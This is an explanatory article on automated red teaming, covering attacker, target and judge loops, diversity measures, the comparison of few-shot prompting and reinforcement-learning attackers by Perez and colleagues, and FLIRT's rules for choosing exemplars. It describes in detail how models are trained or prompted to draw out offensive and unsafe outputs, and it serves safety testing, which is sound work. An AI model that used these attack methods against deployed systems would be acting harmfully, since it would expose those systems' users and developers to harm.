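# Automated Red Teaming by In-Context Learning: How Example Attacks Are Selected, and How the Method Compares with Reinforcement Learning

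## How one language model tests another

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI model behave in ways its developers want to prevent. With a chatbot, such an input might be a question that draws out an insult or a stranger's phone number. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse.

Human testers did this work first and still do much of it, but they are expensive and miss some failures. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this episode and proposes using a second language model to do part of the search for such failures.

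### The attack loop

An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, which is the one under test, answers it. A judge then scores how harmful the answer is, and that score changes what the attacker does next. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

The judge can be a large model, a small classifier or a few lines of code. Perez and colleagues trained a classifier to detect offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, about two hundred times the classifier's size. They needed only a pattern-matching rule to find leaked social security numbers. The method doesn't require access to the target's internals, so it also works on a commercial model that testers can reach only by sending it text.

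Some newer versions train the target as well. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a set-up in which each successful attack becomes a training example that teaches the target to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave. The target is then slightly harder to attack in the next round.

### What the judge decides

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, which *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks, with a language model judging each answer. The judge normally scores the answer, and a cutoff determines whether the attack succeeded. In *OpenRT* (2026), the judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, and any score past a set threshold counts as a success. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as unsafe when its classifier gives it a probability above 0.5. Moving the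 cutoff changes the success rate even if the attacks stay the same, so success rates from different judges are hard to compare.

Judges can raise false alarms and miss real failures. False alarms take up some of a reviewer's time, but missed failures are worse because nobody goes looking for them. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff for flagging a failure, which catches more of them but also raises more false alarms.

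The loop adds a further problem, because the attacker also learns from the judge's errors. If the classifier wrongly labels an answer harmful, the attack that produced it is rewarded as if it had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by rescoring attacks with a second classifier that had not been used in training. Success fell sharply for the attacker they had trained purely to maximise the first classifier's score. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested *FLIRT*, a system that improves its attacks by editing the examples in the attacker's prompt, by flipping up to 20% of the judge's labels at random. Their most successful method still outperformed the others. This suggests that the method tolerates random errors, but those are easier to withstand than systematic ones because they have no pattern that an attacker can learn to exploit.

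### Two meanings of "toxicity"

Papers in this field use "toxicity" for two things. Prompt toxicity is how offensive the attack is, and output toxicity is how offensive the target's answer is. The two don't always match, because a target may politely refuse an offensive question or give an offensive answer to an innocent one.

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) measure an attack's success by the toxicity of the target model's output. Mehrabi and colleagues use "toxicity" for both prompts and responses. Their "low-toxicity" goal concerns the wording of the prompt, but when they attack a text model, they report the toxicity of its responses.

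The difference matters because a filter on incoming messages can catch a toxic prompt but will probably let a mild one through. Mild prompts are also closer to what ordinary users type. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from attackers trained by reward and 2.3% of those from a model working from a one-line instruction. They concluded that people and models tend to find different failures, which is a reason to use both.

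### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless case. The prompt pairs "the sea", "oysters" and "the window" with their French translations, then ends with "cheese" and a blank. The examples alone show that the task is translation into French, so the model should fill in "fromage".

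Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability systematically in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Researchers still use their names for the different kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments because that was how many fitted in GPT-3's prompt. Unlike few-shot prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It also usually takes thousands of labelled examples.

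It is less clear why in-context learning works. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms "still largely unknown" but offer a partial explanation. They show that running a transformer block (the repeated unit of a language model) with examples in its context is mathematically equivalent to running it without them on slightly altered weights. The alteration lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

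Red teamers use the same technique with attacks instead of French vocabulary. They put a few successful attacks in the attacker model's prompt and ask the model for another. Each example attack in the prompt is called an exemplar. The exemplars present at the start, usually written by a person, are called seed prompts.

### Two places to store feedback

For the attacker to improve, the judge's score must change either the attacker's prompt or its weights.

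An attacker model can keep what it learns in its prompt, as a list of example attacks. When a new attack succeeds, the system may add it to the list or replace an older example with it, and the attacker imitates the revised list on its next turn. This requires no training, and a tester can read the list to see exactly what the attacker is copying. But a prompt has limited space, and when an example is removed, the attacker loses what it gained from that example unless the system keeps a copy elsewhere.

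A reinforcement-learning attacker stores the feedback in its weights. Training raises the probability of the kinds of attack that earned a reward, and the change persists without examples in the prompt. This takes far more attempts than in-context learning. In each of Tava's runs, the attacker wrote 36,864 training attacks to produce 24 weight updates. Over those updates, its typical success rate in training rose from about 4% to about 40%, even though the target was learning to refuse at the same time. The result is also harder to inspect, because nobody can read the weights the way they can read a list of examples.

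### Why success is not enough

An attacker that finds one trick and produces a hundred variants of it, all successful, has a perfect success rate but reveals only one weakness to the developers. Training the target on those attacks mostly teaches it to refuse that one trick.

Zhao and colleagues have some direct evidence that more varied attacks make better safety training data. They collected successful attacks from three attackers that differed in how varied their output was, paired each attack with a refusal, mixed in ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned a GPT-2-sized chat model on each set. On separate attack benchmarks, the more varied the training attacks, the better the model resisted. The two more varied attackers had almost the same success rate (about 69%), so success rate can't explain the gap between the models trained on their attacks. This is one experiment on a small model,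 and the attack sets may have differed in ways other than variety.

The least varied of those attackers succeeded 88.5% of the time with attacks that were nearly copies of each other. But success and variety don't have to conflict. Among the attackers that *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compares, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse successful attacks.

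### Four measures of diversity

"Diverse" has no single definition in this literature, and different measures can rank the same sets of prompts in opposite orders. Two invented sets of 100 prompts illustrate this. Every prompt in Set A uses the same template with a different noun. A harmless example of such a template is "Please write a short poem about a ___ in the rain". Set B contains ten distinct prompts, each using a quite different tactic and repeated word for word ten times.

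The simplest measure is the share of unique prompts, which Mehrabi and colleagues report for FLIRT. Set A scores 100% and Set B scores 10%. A prompt counts as new if even one word differs, so this measure detects only exact repetition.

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, and lower is better. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that checks how many of a sentence's short word sequences also occur in reference sentences. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a diversity measure by comparing each text in a set *V* with all the others and averaging:

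$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{BLEU}(t,\ V \setminus \{t\})$$

The stand-in template has eleven words, including the noun. Every prompt therefore shares 10 of its 11 words with the others, as well as 8 of its 10 two-word sequences, 6 of its 9 three-word sequences and 4 of its 8 four-word sequences. Standard BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four fractions, which is 0.70. Set B's score is even worse, at 1.00, because every prompt has exact copies among its references.

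Mean cosine distance tries to get at meaning. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two prompts with vectors *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

and the measure is the average over all pairs. Higher is better. Say that two prompts in Set A are typically 0.15 apart, and that two different prompts in Set B are 0.60 apart. Set A then averages 0.15. Set B averages about 0.55, since 450 of its 4,950 pairs are identical copies at distance zero.

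Coverage measures how many of the categories or tactics on a given list the attacks reach. Higher is better. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a 154-cell grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, such as role play, slang and hypothetical scenarios, and reports the share of cells with at least one attack. Set A reaches 1 of the 11 styles, and Set B could reach 10.

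| Measure | Better | Set A: one template, 100 nouns | Set B: ten tactics, ten copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unique prompts | Higher | 100% | 10% |
| Self-BLEU | Lower | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean cosine distance (invented) | Higher | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Coverage of 11 styles | Higher | 1 | 10 |

Set A scores better on the first two measures, and Set B scores better on the last two. Set B is clearly more useful for finding weaknesses.

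Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that word-overlap measures are poor at detecting diversity of content in real data. Measures based on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than either. But Wang and colleagues point out that two prompts can be far apart in embedding space and still use the same style of attack. For example, replacing "volcano" with "violin" changes the topic of a prompt but not the attack.

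Rewarding an attacker for one measure can also lower its score on another. When Zhao and colleagues changed their attacker's novelty reward to track average cosine distance more directly, the distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while word-level diversity fell from 0.834 to 0.792. The rise is about as large as the variation between runs and the fall is somewhat larger than that variation, but each version had only three runs.

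Zhao and colleagues label the column of word-level figures "Self-BLEU" but mark higher values as better, so a high number there means little overlap, the reverse of ordinary Self-BLEU. Some researchers report cosine similarity, where lower is better, instead of distance.

Sample size also affects diversity scores. Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the others in its set, so a large set gives each prompt more chances to overlap and can score worse than a small set from the same attacker. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the score over 100 random samples of equal size. Coverage favors larger sets, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to hit a new category. *CoFiBreak* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling each method's successful attacks 80 times and plotting the average number of distinct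 strategies against the number of attacks.

Coverage also depends on the catalogue of techniques used to measure it. A system that builds its attacks from that same catalogue will score well. *AutoPI* (2026) builds its attacks on AI agents this way, so it also reports embedding distance as a check that doesn't require a catalogue.

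## The first comparison of example prompting and reinforcement learning

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published tests of four methods for writing attacks on a chatbot. One method prompted a language model with examples to imitate, and another trained a model with reinforcement learning. The study was the first to compare these two approaches directly, using the same chatbot and the same judge for all four methods.

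The chatbot ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The only thing keeping it polite was a prompt before each conversation that described a respectful, polite assistant. Gopher had not been trained to refuse requests, so an attacker didn't need a jailbreak, and even an ordinary question sometimes led it to insult the user.

Gopher also served as the attacker, using a different prompt to write questions that could open a conversation. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was offensive, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counted as a successful attack. Roughly one in six of the judge's labels were wrong on a benchmark of conversations between people and chatbots.

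### A pool of half a million questions

The simplest method was zero-shot generation. Perez and colleagues gave the attacker, Gopher, the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and kept the first question it wrote. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

That rate is low, but the method required almost no human effort and produced a large pool of scored questions, which the other three methods all build on.

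### How stochastic few-shot generation works

Stochastic few-shot generation uses the pool as a source of exemplars:

1. The target answers every question in the pool, and the judge gives each answer a score *r* between 0 and 1.
2. The system draws five different questions at random, favoring those with high scores, and writes them into the attacker's prompt as items 1 to 5 of the list.
3. The attacker writes item 6, which is the new attack.
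4. For the next attack, the system draws again from the same pool.

The chance of drawing a question *x* follows the rule

$$P(x) \propto e^{r(x)/T}$$

where *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. Perez and colleagues set it to 1/10. Compare a question that scored 0.9 with one that scored 0.5. The difference of 0.4, divided by 1/10, is 4, so the first question is *e*⁴, or about 55, times likelier to be drawn.

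The temperature strongly affects how often successful attacks are drawn. Suppose 3.7% of the questions in a pool score 0.90 and the rest score 0.05. At *T* = 1, only about 8% of the draws are successful attacks, and most prompts contain none. At *T* = 1/10, more than 99% of the draws are successful attacks. The attacker then sees almost only questions that worked, but usually a different five each time, which helps keep its output varied.

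### The reinforcement-learning attacker

Perez and colleagues first trained a supervised attacker by fine-tuning Gopher on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions. They went through the data only once, to avoid overfitting and preserve variety. This model was one of the four attackers compared and the starting point for reinforcement learning.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the attacker wrote a question, the chatbot answered, and the attacker received a reward of

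$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.30, and 0.99 gives 4.61. Any output without a question mark gets a reward of −3. The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, also learns to predict the reward. It raises the probability of questions that get a higher reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that get a lower one.

An attacker that maximizes its average reward does best by repeating its highest-reward prompt, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Suppose an attacker can write only three prompts, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If it writes them equally often, its average reward is 0.5. Every shift towards C raises the average, which peaks at 0.9 when the attacker writes only C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a perfect reward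 and thorough exploration wouldn't prevent this repetition.

The objective also doesn't favor variety when many prompts earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) looks at rewards that are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under these rewards, an attacker that always writes the same successful prompt gets the same average as an attacker that writes thousands of different ones.

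The usual remedy, which Perez and colleagues adopted, is to charge the attacker for drifting away from the model it started as. Write *p*₀(*x*) for the probability that the initial model writes prompt *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the trained attacker does. The attacker now maximizes

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,R(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the attacker concentrates on prompts that the initial model would rarely write. The number *β* controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Perez and colleagues set this strength by weighting the penalty by *α* and the reward part of the training loss by 1 − *α*, and tried *α* = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

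### The same formula behind both methods

The penalized objective has an exact best solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the initial one by an exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

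Putting this into the objective makes *p*₀ cancel, and what remains is

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker. The sum is another KL divergence, this time from *p*\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when *q* equals *p*\*.

The three lettered prompts show what this distribution looks like. Suppose the initial model mostly writes A, the least effective:

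| Prompt | Reward | Initial model | *β* = 0.4 | *β* = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 70% | 40% | 0.4% | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 25% | 39% | 8.4% | 0% |
| C | 0.9 | 5% | 21% | 91.2% | 100% |

The few-shot sampling rule has the same form, with *T* in place of *β*. It omits *p*₀ because the kinds of question that Gopher tends to write already appear more often in the pool. Dropping duplicates weakens this effect a little, since a question that Gopher writes a hundred times counts only once. Drawing from the pool with weights of *e*^(*r*/*T*) is therefore roughly like drawing from the initial distribution multiplied by an exponential of the score.

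The match isn't exact, because the reinforcement-learning attacker started from the supervised model and its reward was −log(1 − *r*), which keeps climbing as *r* approaches 1. Taking *α* = 0.3 at face value gives *β* = 0.43, which favors a question that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.5 by a factor of about 43, close to the few-shot rule's 55. But it favors a question that scores 0.999 over one that scores 0.9 by a factor of about 46,000, compared with 2.7 under the few-shot rule. These figures are rough because the training code also rescaled its reward estimates, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still had a much stronger incentive to find the few questions that almost never fail.

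The two methods differ more in how they approximate their ideal distributions. Korbak and colleagues divide methods into those that search for model weights whose output comes close to the ideal and those that leave the weights alone and change how the model generates text. Reinforcement learning belongs to the first group, and stochastic few-shot generation fits best in the second. It draws five samples from something like the ideal distribution and relies on the attacker to produce a sixth. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes few-shot prompting as a process in which the model implicitly infers the distribution behind the examples and samples from it.

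As an approximation, imitation loses effectiveness because a question can resemble five successful attacks without succeeding itself, while reinforcement learning tends to lose variety. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of which are successes. One imperfect attacker succeeds 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right balance among the three. Another succeeds 98% of the time but writes a single output 88% of the time. Once the penalty is weak enough, the second attacker scores higher on the objective, although it is much further from the ideal.

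A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee that the ideal itself is varied. Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with preserving the initial model's diversity. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates that at a commonly used setting of *β* = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times likelier than another that started out equally probable. At that setting, the penalty does almost nothing to keep the output varied.

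### What each attacker found

Perez and colleagues compared the attackers with each other and with paid human adversaries who had written questions for an earlier dataset. That dataset had 2,598 opening questions, so they measured variety using the same number from each attacker.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU, 0–100 (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
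| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot, *T* = 1/10 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Few-shot generation doubled the zero-shot success rate with very little loss of variety. The supervised attacker's success rate was within one percentage point of few-shot generation's, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of this size, but its questions were less varied.

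Reinforcement learning reached far higher success rates, but its questions became far less varied as the penalty weakened. At *α* = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Invisibility was already one of many themes among the successful zero-shot attacks, and training made it the theme of most questions. Training also narrows the output of newer models, though less severely. In three runs in 2026, Tava found that trained attackers kept only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's spread.

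Perez and colleagues concluded that zero-shot generation, few-shot generation, reinforcement learning and the human adversaries form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none of them beats another on both success and variety. The supervised attacker is not on the frontier, because the human questions were both more successful and more varied. Whether few-shot generation belongs on it depends on how variety is measured. Its questions were more varied than the human ones by Self-BLEU but less varied by unique three-word sequences, and the second measure puts the human questions ahead on both success and variety.

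The main comparison also tested reinforcement learning at three penalty strengths but few-shot generation at only one temperature. A side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter attacker suggests that this understated how well the few-shot method can perform. When Perez and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 33.1 to 33.7. The small model nearly matched the success rate of the mildest reinforcement-learning attacker, with much more varied wording, at one-fortieth the size. Some of the extra variety came from the small model itself, whose zero-shot questions were already more varied than the large model's, and nobody trained a small reinforcement-learning attacker for comparison.

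At the lower temperature, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, about the same as for the human adversaries. The attacker picked up this toxicity by imitating the most successful questions. The diversity scores don't measure this drawback.

### The limits of a single pool

Stochastic few-shot generation improves on its pool only once. A new question that works isn't added to the pool, so later prompts draw their examples from the same original questions.

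The pool must also contain some successes at the start. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that if the zero-shot questions all fail, no temperature will produce a successful exemplar. Temperature only magnifies existing differences in score. Suppose a better-defended chatbot gives an offensive answer to one zero-shot question in 100,000. A pool of 500,000 would contain about five successes, and a low temperature would put much the same five in every prompt. A pool of 1,000, the size Mehrabi and colleagues used when they re-ran the method against image generators, would almost certainly contain none.

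A bigger pool of questions helps, but the target has to answer all of them before the first few-shot attack. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* calls this prohibitive for testers who can send only a limited number of queries.

The reinforcement-learning attacker also depended on the pool, since it started from a model trained on the pool's successful questions. But it continued to get feedback on every question it wrote. Mehrabi and colleagues designed FLIRT to bring similar continuing feedback to example prompting. FLIRT starts with a handful of seed prompts instead of a large pool, and a successful new attack can become an example for the next one.

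## How FLIRT chooses its example attacks

Amazon's Alexa group released FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) in August 2023, and Mehrabi and colleagues presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. They designed it mainly to test text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, though it also works on text models. Their main attacking model was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Gopher. Amazon later adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models for needless refusals as well as harmful answers, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

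### One attack at a time

The attacker's prompt has five parts: an instruction that describes the task, and four exemplars. The instruction never changes. The first four exemplars are seed prompts, which people wrote because they expected them to make an image generator produce something unsafe. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The attacker reads the instruction and the four exemplars and writes one new attack.
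2. The target turns the attack into an image.
3. Two classifiers judge the image. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 looks for inappropriate content more generally. If either one gives a probability of at least 0.5, the attack counts as a success.
4. After a success, an update rule decides whether the new attack enters the list and which exemplar it replaces. After a failure, the list stays as it was.

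A standard FLIRT run sends the target 1,000 prompts, one per iteration. When Mehrabi and colleagues re-ran stochastic few-shot generation for comparison, that method needed 2,000 prompts, half of them to build its pool.

A failed attack does not change the prompt, so the attacker model receives the same one on the next iteration. Its output differs only because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from up to 50 likely candidates.

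FLIRT ignores failed attacks rather than showing them to the attacker as examples of what to avoid. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tested this choice in a system that logs every attempt and draws examples from the log. Against Meta's Llama Maverick, the attack success rate was 33.0% when the attacker saw only earlier successes, 21.7% with a random mix of labelled successes and failures, and 16.2% with only failures. These results support FLIRT's choice. But most attacks in the log had failed, so the random mix probably contained few successes, and a more balanced mix might have done better.

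### Two rules based on order of arrival

Mehrabi and colleagues tried four update rules and called them "attack strategies". *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), which uses FLIRT as a baseline, describes them as strategies for "demonstration selection". The second name is clearer because the rules only determine which examples the attacker receives.

First-in-first-out treats the list as a queue. Each successful attack joins the end, and the exemplar at the front drops out. If the seeds are A, B, C and D, the list after the first success, N₁, is B, C, D, N₁. After the fourth success, it is N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄, so the attacker is imitating only its own earlier output. Mehrabi and colleagues warn that later attacks may drift away from what the seeds were meant to test and succeed less often. The judge can't prevent this drift because it checks only whether an image is unsafe, not whether it contains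 the kind of unsafe content the seeds were meant to elicit.

Last-in-first-out treats the list as a stack and replaces only the top item. The first success gives A, B, C, N₁, the second gives A, B, C, N₂, and so on. Three human-written seeds stay in the prompt for the whole run, which keeps the attacks close to the original intent. However, the prompt never holds more than one generated attack, and each success has no further influence once the next one replaces it.

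Both rules accept every success, however narrow. An attack that the judge scores at 0.51 can replace one that it scored at 0.99.

### Choosing exemplars by score

The scoring rule admits a new attack only if it improves the list. Write the current list of *m* exemplars as *X* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ). When a new attack *N* succeeds, FLIRT builds *m* alternative lists, each with one exemplar replaced by *N*. Together with the unchanged list, that makes *m* + 1 candidates, or five when there are four exemplars. FLIRT keeps the candidate with the highest score:

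$$X^{\text{next}} = \underset{X' \in \{X,\,X_1,\dots,X_m\}}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,O_i(X')$$

Here *X*ᵢ is the list with its *i*-th exemplar replaced, each *O*ᵢ inside the sum is an objective, and *λ*ᵢ is the weight the tester gives it. Because the unchanged list is one of the candidates, the list's score cannot fall.

Mehrabi and colleagues define three objectives:

$$O_{\text{eff}}(X) = \sum_{l} e(x_l) \qquad O_{\text{div}}(X) = \sum_{l<j} \bigl(1 - \text{Sim}(x_l, x_j)\bigr) \qquad O_{\text{low}}(X) = \sum_{l} \bigl(1 - \text{tox}(x_l)\bigr)$$

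**Effectiveness** is the sum of the judge's unsafety scores for the exemplars' outputs. For images, *e*(*x*) is the sum of the NudeNet and Q16 probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. A failed attack can have a higher *e*(*x*) than a successful one. An image that scores 0.55 on one classifier and 0 on the other succeeds with a total of 0.55, while an image that scores 0.45 on both fails with a total of 0.90, so the scoring rule is never applied to it. The sum also favors images that set off both classifiers, since a violent picture without nudity can score little more than 1, however violent it is.

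For text models, *e*(*x*) is a score from TOXIGEN, a classifier that detects toxic language. The score probably applies to the target's reply, because FLIRT's judge uses TOXIGEN to score replies and the image version of the formula also scores the output. However, the definition describes it as the toxicity of the prompt, which, taken literally, would reward the attacker for writing offensive questions.

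**Diversity** adds up the cosine distance between every pair of exemplars, using embeddings of their text. Four exemplars make six pairs.

**Low toxicity** adds up 1 minus the prompt toxicity of each exemplar. It favors attacks that read as harmless.

In the main experiments, the scoring rule used effectiveness alone. Further experiments added diversity or low toxicity as a second objective.

### A worked example

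For example, a list might contain three exemplars, A, B and C, with effectiveness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A new attack, N, succeeds with a score of 0.95. If effectiveness is the only objective, N should replace C, the weakest exemplar, which raises the list's total score from 2.00 to 2.45.

But N is nearly a copy of A. The cosine similarities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 | | |
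| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| N | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding diversity with a weight of 1 changes the result:

| Candidate list | Effectiveness | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (no change) | 2.00 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| N, B, C (replace A) | 2.05 | 2.2 | **4.25** |
| A, N, C (replace B) | 2.35 | 1.6 | 3.95 |
| A, B, N (replace C) | 2.45 | 1.6 | 4.05 |

N now replaces A, although A was the most effective exemplar on the list. Keeping both would fill two of the three places with almost the same attack. Replacing A raises effectiveness by only 0.05, but it also makes the list more varied, because N is less like B and C than A was.

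Replacing A is better than replacing C only when the weight on diversity is above two-thirds. Below that, C's low effectiveness matters more than the overlap between A and N.

Mehrabi and colleagues describe diversity as an average over pairs, but their formula is a sum. Averaging the three distances in this example has the same effect as cutting the weight from 1 to one-third. The totals become 2.78 for replacing A and 2.98 for replacing C, so the rule makes the opposite choice. With four exemplars the difference is larger, because the average is a sixth of the sum. A tester who reuses a published weight therefore needs to know whether it was chosen for the sum or the average.

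### When replacing the weakest exemplar is enough

For effectiveness and low toxicity, FLIRT doesn't need to build the alternative lists. Each exemplar has its own score, *s*(*x*), and the list's score is the sum of them. Replacing *x*ᵢ with *N* changes the total by

$$s(N) - s(x_i)$$

This is largest when *x*ᵢ has the lowest score, and it is positive only if *N* scores higher than that exemplar. So FLIRT can replace the lowest-scoring exemplar with *N* if *N* scores higher, and otherwise leave the list unchanged. Mehrabi and colleagues call this the greedy algorithm. It always reaches the same total as the full comparison and needs to store only one number per exemplar.

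Low toxicity shows how this shortcut can turn away a very effective attack. Suppose that the weight is again 1 and the prompts have the following toxicity scores:

| Prompt | Effectiveness | Prompt toxicity | Effectiveness + (1 − toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.30 |
| N | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

The lowest-scoring exemplar is now A, with 1.10. N scores only 1.05, so FLIRT rejects it, even though it was the most effective attack. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues gave low toxicity a weight of 0.5. With that weight, N would score 1.00 and replace C, which would score 0.90.

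The shortcut fails for diversity because an exemplar has no diversity score of its own. Its contribution depends on what else is on the list. With effectiveness at weight 1 and diversity at weight *λ*, replacing *x*ᵢ with *N* changes the total by

$$e(N) - e(x_i) + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[\text{Sim}(x_i, x_j) - \text{Sim}(N, x_j)\bigr]$$

The last term compares *N* with every exemplar except the one *N* would replace. If *N* is nearly identical to A, that similarity counts against every swap except the one that removes A.

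The shortcut can still fail if each exemplar gets a combined score, its effectiveness plus its total distance from the others. In the worked example, A would score 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3, B would score 1.9, and C would score 1.8, so replacing the weakest would remove C. The best choice is to remove A, even though it has the highest combined score. A became redundant only when N appeared, so its redundancy can't be detected from the old list alone.

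The full comparison still takes far less computation than generating the image. With four exemplars, FLIRT scores five lists but has to calculate only four new similarities, those between *N* and each current exemplar.

Diversity also gains influence as the list gets longer. Swapping one exemplar changes one effectiveness score but *m* − 1 distances: three in a list of four exemplars and nine in a list of ten. A weight that balances the two objectives on a short list may therefore let diversity dominate on a long one.

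### What a high-score list keeps

Under the greedy algorithm, the exemplar list always contains the *m* highest-scoring prompts so far, chosen from the seeds and every successful attack. This rule makes the attacker's examples steadily stronger, but it creates two problems.

The first is repetition, because neither of FLIRT's scoring algorithms checks for duplicates. If effectiveness is the only objective and the original list is A, B and C, a word-for-word copy of A that also scores 0.9 would replace C. A second copy would replace B, leaving the attacker with only one attack to imitate. Mehrabi and colleagues added the diversity objective because they observed this kind of repetition in their experiments. With diversity at a weight of 1, replacing C with the first copy would lower the total from 4.0 to 3.8, and replacing B would lower it to 3.7, so the list would not change.

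The second problem is that errors can persist. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless image a very high score, the prompt behind it may stay on the list until the end of the run, because few later attacks can beat that score. The same can happen to a mediocre prompt that produced one unusually harmful image, since the stored score comes from a single attempt. Under first-in-first-out, any mistake leaves the queue after four more successes.

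### The scorer behind low toxicity

The low-toxicity objective depends on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody will be able to rerun this part of FLIRT with its original scorer.

The score was already hard to interpret. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that its scores don't correspond to how severe a text is or how many annotators would object to it. A text that scores 0.8 is therefore not necessarily twice as offensive as one that scores 0.4. FLIRT nevertheless adds these scores to the judge's probabilities, and the size of the differences determines which exemplar it removes.

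Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two FLIRT runs with identical settings could therefore have selected different example attacks just because they happened at different times.

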